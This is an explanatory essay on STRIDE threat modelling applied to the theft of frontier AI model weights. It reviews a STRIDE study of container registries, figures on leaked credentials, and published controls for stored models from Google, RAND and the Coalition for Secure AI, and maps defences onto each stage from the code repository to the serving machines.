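# STRIDE Threat Modelling and the Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights

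## STRIDE, registries and the path model weights take

STRIDE is a method for listing what can go wrong in a computer system, usually while engineers are still designing it. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team using STRIDE draws a diagram of the system and asks which of the six threats could affect each part. The result is a threat model, a structured account of what the system must protect, from whom, and how the protection could fail. Security researchers have applied STRIDE to the stores where companies keep source code and packaged software. Companies that train large AI models run similar stores, some of which hold model weights, the numbers learned in training that give a model its capabilities.

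### Origin and categories

STRIDE comes from Microsoft. In *The Threats To Our Products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) recommended it to every product team, with Windows, Office, Exchange and web portals in mind. Their paper ran in an internal journal, and the public could not read it for more than a decade, as Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE*.

Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished three terms that people often use loosely. A threat is anything that could harm the system's resources. A vulnerability is the property of the system that makes the harm possible, and an attack is an action an intruder takes to exploit it. STRIDE classifies threats, so a team can apply it to a design before anyone has written code or found a vulnerability.

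Each category corresponds to a property that a secure system should have. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses the example of an invented company whose salespeople send accounting files to a central server, which turns them into a weekly report. The right-hand column of the table draws on this example.

| Category | Property lost | What it means | In the sales system |
|---|---|---|---|
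| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A rival's machine poses as the company's server and collects the files |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the figures on their way across the internet |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Doing something and plausibly denying it | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies it |
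| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Seeing data without permission | A competitor reads the sales database |
| Denial of service | Availability | Making the system unusable | Nobody can reach the server on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining rights one should not have | An outsider gets the server to run the outsider's own code |

Shostack has called "repudiation" an awful name that most people never come across in daily life. In practice, repudiation is mostly about records. If a company keeps no log of who opened a file, it cannot show afterwards who copied it.

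STRIDE's categories overlap. Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* gives the use of another person's username and password as an example of spoofing. Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished this from information disclosure, in which the intruder reaches the data directly, without having to impersonate a legitimate user. But they also listed spoofing among the things that make disclosure possible. A thief who logs in with a stolen password and copies a secret file therefore belongs in both categories, with the spoofing at the login and the disclosure at the file store. Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying much about such cases. In their example, an attacker who deletes a salesperson's machine from the server's list has both tampered with data and denied someone service, and either label is fine as long as the team writes the threat down.

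### The procedure

*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) lists four steps in the company's procedure: diagramming, threat enumeration, mitigation and validation. Shostack was then in charge of threat modelling in Microsoft's development process.

The drawing is a data flow diagram with four kinds of element. Outside parties are people and systems that the team does not control. Processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows are arrows showing how information moves between the other three. Microsoft added the trust boundary, a dotted line between parts that operate at different levels of privilege. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

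The diagram takes some care to get right. In Hernan and colleagues' first version for the sales system, figures went into a database but nobody read them, because the customer had not mentioned a reader. They treated this as an error and added a reader. They also removed the accounting programs on the salespeople's laptops from the diagram and showed the whole client side as outside parties, because an attacker does not have to use the company's own software to connect to its server.

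Then come the questions. Early teams simply brainstormed, which gave uneven results even among experts. An unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard led Microsoft to a more regular scheme, STRIDE per element, which matches threats to the kind of element:

- Outside parties: spoofing and repudiation.
- Data flows and data stores: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A store that holds logs also gets the repudiation question.
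- Processes: all six.

In the sales system, the flow from the salespeople to the server crosses the trust boundary, so the team asks whether someone could alter the files in transit, read them, or stop them from arriving. The team checks the server program against every STRIDE category. It is easy to miss that the program holds sales data in memory while it works, so an intruder who can read that memory may not need to break into the database.

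A variant, STRIDE per interaction, applies the questions to a pair of components and the exchange between them. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (Wong, Chekole and colleagues, 2021) uses the per-element form to analyse the path software takes from code repository to running application.

Each threat then needs a response. For information disclosure, where someone could read the data, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) has the team pick a confidentiality control, such as an access policy or encryption. For threats in general, Shostack says a team should redesign the system if it can, use a standard defence if it cannot, invent a new defence only with caution, and otherwise accept the risk under a stated policy. The team validates the threat model by checking that the diagram still matches the finished code and that every threat has a response.

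The people who developed STRIDE acknowledged its limits. Hernan and colleagues wrote that a team cannot prove a system secure even after dealing with every threat to every component, because threats often appear only when someone joins systems together and breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. Shostack said the list of threats per element reflected the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he did not claim that it applies everywhere. Kohnfelder and Garg had already put some dangers "beyond the basic threats", including rogue administrators, against whom they thought a product could do very little, and physical security, which most software design takes for granted.

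Shostack also noted that threat modelling can start from the software, the assets worth protecting, or the attacker and the attacker's resources. STRIDE per element starts from the software. The starting point affects what an analyst notices, and much of the disagreement over how to protect model weights comes from this choice.

STRIDE is still in use. Students learn it, for instance, from the University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025). The maintainers of containerd, a program that fetches packaged applications and runs them on a machine, publish a threat model sorted by STRIDE category, which cites vulnerabilities with 2026 identifiers. Of its 25 entries, 15 involve elevation of privilege, eight involve information disclosure and only one is filed under repudiation. The link between containerd and the store it fetches from is one of six trust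 boundaries in the model. An attacker could intercept traffic on that link, compromising authentication and confidentiality, and the defence is to require verified, encrypted connections. The maintainers don't class six of the 25 entries as vulnerabilities because the attacker would already need administrator-level control of the machine, so the rogue administrator of 1999 is still mostly out of scope.

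### Repositories, registries and what they hold

A repository, such as one on GitHub, stores source code and its history. Machines in a data centre usually run container images built from that code, each of which packages an application with the libraries it needs. A registry stores these images and other built artefacts, and machines fetch them by name and version.

*NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards agency, divides the life of a container image into three phases. First, developers build, test and sign the image. They then send it to a registry, which catalogues it. Finally, a management program called an orchestrator pulls a copy onto a host machine and starts it. Much of this is automated. An image that passes its tests can go straight to the registry, and its arrival there can trigger deployment.

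Registries keep track of their contents with hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a whole file, and NIST's *hash function* entry compares it to a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with an approved hash function nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Distribution Spec*, an open standard for registries, makes stored content addressable by its hash, which the standard calls a digest. People mostly use a readable tag instead, such as a version number, and the registry looks up the matching digest.

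A matching hash shows that a file is the expected one, but not who made it. A digital signature also shows who signed the file, because the signer creates the signature with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, signatures provide authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation, but not confidentiality. In STRIDE's terms, they help against spoofing, tampering and repudiation but not information disclosure, because a thief can copy a signed file as easily as an unsigned one.

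A credential is a password, token or key that proves identity to a system. Developers need credentials to change code in a repository, and automated programs need them to send images to a registry or fetch them. Wong and colleagues list credentials, along with source code and sensitive data, among the things attackers steal from repositories and registries. The owner of a stolen credential can revoke it, so that it no longer works, and issue a new one.

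### Weights, checkpoints and the five stages

The research organization RAND (2024) uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns by training on massive datasets. It defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its time. The weights of such a model are ordinary files, though RAND put their size in the terabytes. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

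Training takes a long time and hardware fails along the way, so developers save copies of the weights at intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. If a run breaks down, they can resume from the latest checkpoint, and they can also go back to earlier ones to compare how the model behaved. One training run can therefore leave many copies of the weights, of differing quality. (The containerd threat model also uses the word "checkpoint", but for the saved state of a running container, which is a different thing.)

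Weights pass through five stages on the way from code to users. The table matches each stage to its closest counterpart in the lifecycle of a container image.

| Stage | What happens there | Element in a data flow diagram | Counterpart for a container image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Staff keep the code for training and serving | Data store | Code repository |
| Training cluster | Processors run the training code and compute the weights | Process | Build system |
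| Checkpoint store | The training program saves copies of the weights | Data store | None |
| Internal model registry | Staff keep chosen versions under a name and version number | Data store | Image registry |
| Serving machines | Processors load the weights and answer users' requests | Process | Host machine |

This is a simplification. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's research environment at a high level and mentions most of these parts, but it refers simply to storage that contains model weights, without separating checkpoints from finished models. Other companies may well divide the path differently.

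OpenAI's account shows what the stages look like in practice. At the code stage, more than one person must approve a change to infrastructure code before it enters the deployment branch. The training clusters run on Microsoft's Azure cloud under Kubernetes, a widely used container orchestrator, so at least one frontier developer trains its models on the kind of software that the container researchers studied. Access to storage that holds weights also needs approval from several people and expires after a set time. Outgoing network traffic may go only to destinations on an approved list.

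At the first stage, the weights do not exist yet. The repository holds the know-how behind the model and the code that will later run on machines with access to the weights. A later RAND report contrasts weights, which a company can gather in one place and guard, with know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

At the last stage the weights are in use, and the point about memory from the sales example applies again. Encryption protects a file in storage, but ordinary serving software decrypts the weights before computing with them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes to reduce this exposure with processors that let weights stay encrypted until they load. Even then, the serving machines must constantly accept outside requests, which puts a trust boundary right beside the most valuable data in the system.

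An analyst using STRIDE checks for information disclosure at each of the five stages and on every flow between them. The other categories also apply to weights, since an attacker might tamper with a checkpoint or bring down the serving machines. RAND, by contrast, limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry, and excluded integrity and availability.

Some findings about repositories and registries may not hold when the thing stored is a frontier model. A finding here is a claim about which property is lost, which component loses it, and which defence helps. Some of these claims depend only on how people and programs get into a store, so they probably don't change with the contents. Others rely on assumptions about the contents, such as that a scanner can read them, that the owner can rebuild them cheaply, or that replacing what was stolen ends the harm. Those assumptions hold well enough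 for code and passwords, but we need evidence to know whether they hold for weights.

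## What the STRIDE study of containers found

Wong, Chekole and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security of Containers*, applied STRIDE to the route that software takes from a developer's code to a running application. The paper is the journal version of their 2021 preprint, with more incidents and many more references to published vulnerabilities. They used the threat model to organise a survey of existing research and did not attack any systems or scan any container images. Their figures therefore come from other people's studies, press reports and public lists of vulnerabilities. The study does not discuss model weights.

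### The diagram and its weak points

The study uses Docker, the most widely used software for running containers, as its example. A container is a running copy of a container image. In the diagram, a developer writes code and instructions for packaging it, then uploads both to GitHub. A build process turns them into an image and sends it to Docker Hub, a public registry. A machine called the Docker host then fetches the image and runs it.

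The developer is an outside party in STRIDE's terms, and GitHub and Docker Hub are data stores. Five data flows connect the parts. Four of the seven processes are on the Docker host: two containers, the Docker engine that starts them and keeps them apart, and the kernel. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and hardware. All the containers on a host share one kernel, whereas each virtual machine has its own.

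Wong and colleagues found twelve vulnerabilities in this system, which fall into four groups:

- **Stores:** GitHub and Docker Hub had weak password rules and did not insist on a second proof of identity at login. Neither checked uploads for passwords and keys that developers had left in the files. Docker Hub also accepted unsigned images and images with out-of-date software.
- **Build and transfer:** Images could travel over unencrypted connections, and automated pipelines moved code into production with little human oversight.
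- **Running containers:** Some containers had control interfaces open to the internet. Developers could not patch a running container and had to rebuild the image instead. Activity logs could fill up the host's disk.
- **Kernel:** Containers deal with the kernel directly, the Linux kernel has thousands of known flaws, and an intruder who takes control of it can reach every container on the machine.

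The evidence for the twelve is uneven. The main example of unencrypted transfer, for instance, is a flaw in LXC, another piece of container software, and not in Docker Hub. Wong and colleagues put most emphasis on weak password controls, unpatched images and direct access to the kernel, partly because of the number and severity of the published vulnerabilities they had matched to each. The counts are only a rough guide. The nine they list for password controls, for example, are a sample from what they call "dozens".

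The study then classifies the harm from each threat into four consequences: unauthorized disclosure, deception (a victim accepts false data as true), disruption (normal operation stops) and usurpation (an outsider takes control of the system). A threat can have several consequences.

### Threats to GitHub and Docker Hub

Credential theft appears twice in the study, as information disclosure when someone exposes a password or key and as spoofing when a thief logs in with it.

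The study describes many real cases of information disclosure. Starbucks developers left keys in a GitHub repository, and an outsider could have used them to get into a system for managing the company's user accounts. Starbucks removed the repository and revoked the keys. A GitHub user published a spreadsheet of logins to Brazilian government health systems, which exposed the personal data of millions of COVID-19 patients. In other cases, source code leaked. Nissan's was on a server that still had its default username and password, and an outsider obtained code for Mercedes-Benz car components by registering an account on the company's code portal.

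For spoofing, the study describes a thief who logs in to GitHub as a developer and adds malicious code. An automated pipeline can then build that code into an image, send the image to Docker Hub and start it on the host, all within minutes. In this case disclosure led to spoofing, which can then lead to tampering. Wong and colleagues list deception as the first consequence of a stolen GitHub login, followed by unauthorized disclosure. They were mostly thinking of an intruder who wants to put something into the store. A thief who only wants to copy what is there could do so after logging in, without adding any code.

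The Docker Hub breach of 2019 shows why it helps to separate these steps. Intruders got into a database and exposed the usernames and hashed passwords of 190,000 users, a figure that Wong and colleagues took from press reports of that spring. The database held only hashes, so the intruders did not get the passwords themselves. The study classifies the breach as both information disclosure and tampering, because someone with access to a user's account could change that user's images. But it cites no case in which anyone did so after the breach, so the evidence supports disclosure but only the possibility of tampering.

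A thief can also impersonate the store or its contents. Criminals have opened a Docker Hub account with a name one typo away from a legitimate one, and have uploaded images labelled as Alpine, a popular version of Linux, that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. Someone could in principle impersonate GitHub or Docker Hub itself and collect what developers upload, but Wong and colleagues found no report of this.

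Tampering can also happen during the build, before the image reaches the registry. The owner may then sign the altered image without noticing, and the signature will look valid.

The study's best-known figure, that 51% of about four million Docker Hub images had at least one critical vulnerability, comes from a December 2020 news report. The same report listed 6,432 images, or 0.16%, as malicious. Wong and colleagues misread their source at one point, writing that almost half of the images contain malware. A vulnerability is usually an accidental flaw in out-of-date software, and most of the vulnerable images were unpatched rather than malicious. In another study they cite, covering more than two million images, developers took 181 days on average to fix a flaw in a piece of software and another 422 days to get the fix into the images that used it.

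### Threats that come from the shared kernel

The study ends with a table of 19 threats. Five concern GitHub or Docker Hub, four concern building and moving software, and ten involve the kernel that containers share. The table below groups them this way.

| STRIDE category | GitHub and Docker Hub | Build and transfer | Host and shared kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Login with a stolen GitHub credential; imitation of either store; look-alike accounts and images | None | False network addresses passed between containers |
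| Tampering | Altered images after an account breach | Altered images on the way to the host, in an automated pipeline or during the build | None |
| Repudiation | None | None | Disabled or altered logs; overwritten logs |
| Information disclosure | Exposed keys and passwords | None | Risky settings at start-up; leaks between containers |
| Denial of service | None | Interrupted transfers | Exhausted processor, memory or disk |
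| Elevation of privilege | None | None | Needless administrator rights; open network ports; excess access to the kernel; attacks on the kernel |

All four entries for elevation of privilege are in the last column. By default, containers run with administrator rights, so an intruder who breaks out of one may gain control of the whole host. Wong and colleagues conclude that many of the vulnerabilities they found come from shared access to the kernel. This finding is about running software on a shared machine, so it doesn't depend on what the registry contains.

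Most of the denial-of-service threats also come from sharing. In one experiment the study cites, a single misbehaving container cut the host's processor and memory performance by 95%. The researchers found little evidence that attackers had ever brought down GitHub or Docker Hub.

Both repudiation entries are about logs on the host, which an intruder might switch off, change or bury under junk. Wong and colleagues found no report of a real attack on Docker's logs. They don't consider the stores' own records of who logged in and what they downloaded, which an owner would need if they suspected that someone had copied a file from a registry.

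### Defences and their limits

Wong and colleagues recommend two-factor login to protect against stolen passwords. It asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. They cite findings that 99.9% of breached accounts had not used it, and that even codes sent by text message could stop all automated attacks and 96% of phishing attacks. They add that two-factor login takes staff time, that attackers can intercept text messages, and that thieves have reportedly stolen codes from an authenticator app.

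The advice for keys and passwords in files is to keep them in an encrypted store and to exclude sensitive files from uploads. Trend Micro's *From Registries to Private Networks* similarly recommends leaving secrets out of images, supplying them only when the container runs, and encrypting them anyway on the assumption that one will eventually slip in. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure helps much if an employee pastes a key somewhere else or an intruder takes over the employee's laptop.

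Signing lets the host reject an image that someone altered after the owner signed it. The weak point is the private key, which thieves can steal too.

Scanning has several limits. The study reports that container scanners were at most 65% accurate. This figure comes from Javed and Toor, who tested three scanners on only 59 images, all based on the Java programming language. It measures how well the scanners found vulnerable software, not passwords. These scanners look for flaws listed in public databases, so they miss any that nobody has disclosed. They also need wide access. In March 2026 attackers got tampered versions of Trivy, a popular scanner, onto Docker Hub. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that anyone who had fetched them during a period of about three days might have exposed cloud credentials and other keys. Here tampering in a registry led to disclosure, the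 reverse of the GitHub example.

The main defence against threats to the host is least privilege, which means giving each container only the rights it needs. By default, Docker let containers make 331 kinds of request to the kernel, but in one experiment a database container needed only 116 of them while starting and 58 while running. Researchers have built tools that block unneeded requests or raise an alarm at unusual ones. One alarm system was 74% accurate on 24 common applications, and another had been tested on only one database program.

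Some of the proposals were not very practical. The study discusses making logs tamper-proof by recording them on the Bitcoin blockchain, which it calculates would have cost $6.83 per kilobyte in September 2021.

Almost all of these measures are meant to keep intruders out, stop them from altering software, or contain them on the host. None would slow a thief who has logged in to a store with a valid credential and is copying its contents.

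### What GitHub and Docker have changed

The study's account of GitHub and Docker Hub is now out of date, especially for GitHub. The manuscript, dated February 2023, states that GitHub did not enforce two-factor login. GitHub began requiring it that March for people who contribute code, including those who publish software packages or own an organization's account, according to its *About mandatory two-factor authentication*. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied.

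The rule has gaps that matter for a large company. It does not cover accounts that a business manages through GitHub's enterprise service, or GitHub servers that a business runs on its own premises. A company with valuable private code may well use one of these, in which case its own login policy applies. The rule also does not cover the access tokens that programs use to log in, so a thief with a leaked token does not have to pass the second check. GitHub lets these tokens keep working even if the account's owner ignores the requirement, because automated systems depend on them.

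In February 2024, GitHub also began blocking uploads to public repositories by default if the upload contained a recognisable credential. It had found more than a million leaked secrets in public repositories in the first eight weeks of that year, according to its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). The check covered over 200 types of credential, and users could override it. Private repositories got it only if their owner paid for an extra product. The following month, GitHub announced in *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default* (2024) that it would also switch on secret scanning for new public repositories belonging to personal accounts, but not for those belonging to organizations.

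Docker Hub has mostly added optional login protections. According to its release notes, Docker introduced access tokens in September 2019, a few months after the breach, and a trial version of two-factor login that October. The notes, which run to June 2026, do not mention making two-factor login compulsory, and Docker's help pages explain how to turn it off. Companies that route all logins through their own central system can make this mandatory for Docker Hub. Since September 2024, Docker has required their staff to use a token instead of a password when logging in from the command line.

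Other changes are more directly relevant to theft. Since January 2021, team owners have been able to see a log of activity in their organization and its repositories, which partly fills the gap in the study's treatment of repudiation. In February 2026, Docker added a setting that lets administrators stop anyone in their organization from creating a public repository.

### How many secrets are exposed now

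These defaults have not stopped the leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in public GitHub uploads in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets and added 105 detectors during the year, so part of the rise may come from better detection. Uploads also grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per upload fell slightly. GitGuardian partly credits GitHub's blocking for keeping the rate steady.

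GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones, and suggests that developers take less care when they think nobody outside can see the code. An internal repository is therefore a good source of further credentials for anyone who gets in. In October 2025 a criminal group took 570 gigabytes of data from 28,000 repositories on an internal server of Red Hat's consulting business. The data included clients' keys and passwords, which the group claimed to have used to enter the clients' systems.

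In the academic study *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns and colleagues (2023) found secrets in 8.5% of 337,171 images from Docker Hub and private registries. GitGuardian's more recent figure is 18%, but it covers only images in registries that companies ran themselves and had left open to the internet by mistake, so the two figures don't show a trend. In *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, Morag (2025) of the security company Flare identified 10,456 images uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025 that exposed at least one key, but did not give the total number of images uploaded that month.

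Counts like these can mislead, because many of the strings a scanner flags are not working credentials. In *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, Pagani and Ivanov (2026) searched more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, chosen partly for their popularity and their links to large companies. They found 98,816 possible secrets, but more than 50,000 came from seven files of data that an application had recorded while running. When they tested the types of credential they could check safely, they confirmed only 199 as valid.

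The true number is probably higher than 199. Pagani and Ivanov could not test every type of secret, and some tokens work for only a few minutes after an image appears, so they expire before a later check. Still, the gap between the two numbers is a good reason to distrust headlines about exposed secrets. Of the 199, 81 were keys for services from OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic. Pagani and Ivanov do not report that any of these keys gave access to a company's model weights.

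A handful of working credentials can do a lot of damage, however. Two of the GitHub tokens were in public images from Apache, an open-source software foundation, and had no expiry date. They gave access to private Apache systems, and an attacker could have used them to change the source code of widely used projects. Another token, in a different project's published software, gave administrator rights over 45 repositories. These are real examples of the chain in the STRIDE study: disclosure happens in a registry, spoofing would happen at a repository, and tampering could follow. GitGuardian also found that 40% of the code repository credentials in exposed images still worked, compared with 2% of those on exposed code servers.

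An owner can stop all this by revoking the credential, but many don't. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Morag found that about a quarter of developers removed an exposed secret from Docker Hub within a day or two, but in most cases they left the key active. According to GitGuardian, companies leave credentials active because they have copied the same one into build systems, images and several repositories, and fear that replacing it will break something.

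## The case for treating weights as one more stored artefact

Companies protect model weights with much the same tools as the rest of their software. The weights are files in a store, and people and programs reach them with accounts and tokens. If nothing else about weights matters to their security, most of what Wong and colleagues found about GitHub and Docker Hub should apply to them too, since a stolen login works the same way whatever the store contains.

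Some people who take this view apply ordinary software security to models almost unchanged. Others keep STRIDE but add threats specific to machine learning.

### Models as software

Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google (2024) make the fullest public case for the simpler version in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, which explains how the company protects its own models and concludes: "Rather than creating new solutions, we can approach AI models like traditional software."

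Chaudhuri and colleagues define an artifact as "a serialized set of bits" that software takes in or puts out, such as a dataset, a container image or an AI model. A build is any process that turns some artifacts into others, so training counts as a build. Its inputs are the datasets, the code that defines the model's structure and the library that runs the computation, and its output is the model. Developers then put the model in a hub, which works like a package registry, and others download it from there. The researchers compare diagrams of software development and model development and find the same sequence in both: code under version control, a build, a store for the finished product and someone who downloads it.

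Proponents also treat a model as a kind of program. People can't work out what a model will do by looking at its weights, but a machine interprets them to produce behaviour, much as it interprets compiled code. A company that already controls which programs may run can therefore extend those controls to models.

Google has had such controls for more than a decade. Under Binary Authorization for Borg, its data centres run only approved software. More than one person must approve each code change, and the software must come from a build system hardened against tampering. Google designed the system partly to guard against its own staff, because the chance of employing someone malicious rises as a company grows. The system also helps against outsiders who take over an employee's computer and act with that employee's rights. In 2021 Google published a version for other companies, Supply-chain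 Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). It sets out increasingly strict requirements for provenance, a record of what went into an artefact and how the developer produced it.

Chaudhuri and colleagues say these two systems address nearly every risk they discuss. When they wrote, Google was starting to sign a provenance record for each of its models that tied the model to the account that trained it. With these records, an insider could not overwrite the weights unnoticed.

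Security measures fail when developers don't use them. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, let people sign their uploads, but few did, probably because managing the keys was a chore and signing slowed the upload. Companies may avoid this problem by extending tools their developers already use.

Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that AI development differs from ordinary software development in several ways. Version control for datasets is immature, and datasets are too large for people to review thoroughly. Training is slow and expensive, and often involves improvised steps that nobody records in one place. They see these differences as reasons to extend existing methods, for example by recording the history of data as well as code. The cost of training is harder to address this way. A developer who finds a flaw in a container image can usually build a new one cheaply, but retraining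 a frontier model is a major expense.

Chaudhuri and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not cover confidentiality, which is the biggest gap in their paper for the study of theft. In STRIDE's terms, the paper is mostly about tampering. They mention an attacker copying a model, but only as a step towards producing an altered version that gives objectionable answers. Their controls still offer some indirect protection against theft. Code on the training and serving machines can read the weights, so requiring a second person to approve that code makes it harder for one insider to misuse this access.

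### Published controls for stored models

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) covers the stores themselves in more detail. The coalition, an industry group, had 45 partner organisations in June 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025). One of the paper's editors, Mihai Maruseac, also co-wrote the Google paper, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

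Different teams usually train a model, adapt it to particular tasks and deploy it, storing it between stages. The Coalition for Secure AI considers this storage a critical part of the supply chain. It warns against assuming that a model is safe because a company trained it and stores it internally, since an employee with access to the storage could alter the model and leave few traces. Its main recommendations are access controls, tamper-evident logs, and checkpoint signatures that staff verify before reuse, all of which are familiar from securing container registries.

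However, the coalition does not think ordinary security is enough. It points out that the information a model learns in training is spread across a huge number of weights, so an attacker who alters some of them may change the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect.

The paper says little about theft. It warns that badly configured cloud systems could give outsiders access to a model's parameters, but its threat tables don't list weight theft. It also claims that signing models helps prevent intellectual property theft, which is wrong, or at least misleading, because signatures don't stop anyone from copying a model.

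RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), written for organisations that use or build AI, deals with theft more directly. It lists 19 controls for model weights and matches 16 of them to a threat called "model theft". Its threat names come from existing lists rather than from STRIDE. Several of these lists are by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common security weaknesses, and another is by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

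Most of the 19 controls would suit a payroll database just as well. They include:

- encrypting the files in storage and in transit;
- limiting access by role;
- keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices;
- separating the machines that process weights from other systems;
- patching software;
- using badges, guards and surveillance to control who enters the building.

Differential privacy is the only technique on the list that is specific to data analysis and machine learning. It limits how much a model reveals about any one training record, so it protects the training data rather than the weights.

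RAND's list of controls for protecting weights is mostly ordinary data-centre security, which is good evidence for the view that weights are one more stored artefact. But the list does not show how well each control works, and some controls are oddly matched to threats. For example, RAND lists backups as a control against model theft. A backup helps an owner recover a deleted or damaged model, but it also creates another copy to guard. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the same RAND guide, places the protection of weights in the "Deploy" stage, although weights exist from the first checkpoint onwards.

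The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) also fits weights into an existing scheme. It lists them as one of seven data components of AI, alongside others such as training data and software interfaces, and sorts risks by whether the data is at rest, in motion or in processing. Those states roughly match the stores, flows and processes in a data flow diagram.

The security company Sophos has applied STRIDE to AI systems in an article with examples from 2023. The article sorts attacks by STRIDE category and by whether they affect the infrastructure, the interface or the model. It lists attacks on the supply of models under both spoofing, because the attacker impersonates a trusted source, and elevation of privilege, because an infected model can give the attacker control of the systems around it.

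Under information disclosure, Sophos lists model extraction, in which someone queries a model many times and uses the answers to build an imitation. It has no entry for copying the weights from storage. Its only entry for repudiation is deepfakes, which seem closer to spoofing, and it does not discuss records of who opened the weight files.

### STRIDE at each stage

No published work appears to apply the container study directly to frontier model weights. The table below therefore combines separate sources, none of which has a defence for every threat at every stage. Each cell gives the property at risk and a published defence. An empty cell means that none of these sources offers a defence. "RAND" refers to the 2026 guide.

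| Stage | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Authentication of developers: two-factor login (GitHub) | Integrity of model code: review by two people (Coalition for Secure AI) | | Confidentiality of keys and passwords: blocking uploads that contain them (GitHub) | | Authorization to change code: access controls on the repository (Coalition for Secure AI) |
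| Training cluster | Authentication of the training job: signed record of the account that ran it (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | Integrity of training software: fixed versions with verified hashes (Coalition for Secure AI) | Non-repudiation of training steps: standard records of each run (Coalition for Secure AI) | Confidentiality of weights in use: separation from other systems (RAND) | Availability of the training run: restart from a checkpoint (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | Authorization of staff and programs: only the rights each needs (Coalition for Secure AI) |
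| Checkpoint store | Authentication of users: identity management (Coalition for Secure AI) | Integrity of checkpoints: signatures verified before reuse (Coalition for Secure AI) | Non-repudiation of access: tamper-evident logs (Coalition for Secure AI) | Confidentiality of checkpoints: encryption in storage and in transit (RAND) | Availability of checkpoints: backups (RAND) | Authorization to open checkpoints: access by role (RAND) |
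| Internal model registry | Authentication of a model's source: checks against expected signing keys (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | Integrity of stored models: hashes and signatures (RAND) | Non-repudiation of a model's origin: tamper-proof provenance (Coalition for Secure AI) | Confidentiality of stored models: isolated storage (RAND) | Availability of stored models: backups (RAND) | Authorization to fetch models: central inventory with access control (RAND) |
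| Serving machines | Authentication of users and applications: managed keys and tokens (Coalition for Secure AI) | Integrity of the running model: continuous checks (Coalition for Secure AI) | Non-repudiation of access: logs with alerts for unusual activity (Coalition for Secure AI) | Confidentiality of weights: encryption until they load, still a proposal (OpenAI) | Availability of the service: queues and backup machines for heavy traffic (Coalition for Secure AI) | Authorization to use the model: permissions by role (Coalition for Secure AI) |

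Placing a defence in a particular cell sometimes took judgement. RAND's controls cover weights in general, for example, so most of those in the checkpoint row would also suit the registry, and vice versa. A strict analysis by element would also omit spoofing and elevation of privilege for the three stores, since Microsoft's scheme does not apply those threats to data stores. The table includes them because each stage also involves the people and programs that use the store.

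The table supports the view fairly well. It has a defence in 28 of the 30 cells, and nearly all the defences are standard in software security. The same few measures recur, so a team that has analysed its container registry has already done much of the analysis for its model registry. Both empty cells are in the code repository row, under repudiation and denial of service. Wong and colleagues listed no threats of these kinds to GitHub or Docker Hub either.

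But a full table does not mean that weights are well protected. Half of the entries come from the coalition's paper, which recommends defences without testing them. Some defences also have drawbacks. Checkpoints, for example, protect a training run from crashes but give a thief more files to copy.

Information disclosure is the STRIDE category that matters most for theft, and its defences mostly keep out people without authorised access. Encryption protects a file from someone who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer. It does little against a thief using the account of an employee who is allowed to open the file, because the system will normally decrypt it for that account. Wong and colleagues' defences for containers have the same weakness.

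### Adding threats specific to machine learning

The amended version of the view keeps STRIDE, or at least Microsoft's general approach to threat modelling, and adds to it. In an early example, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, four Microsoft employees (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) wrote guidance to supplement the company's existing security process, so a team would still do its usual threat model first. Microsoft still refers developers to this guidance.

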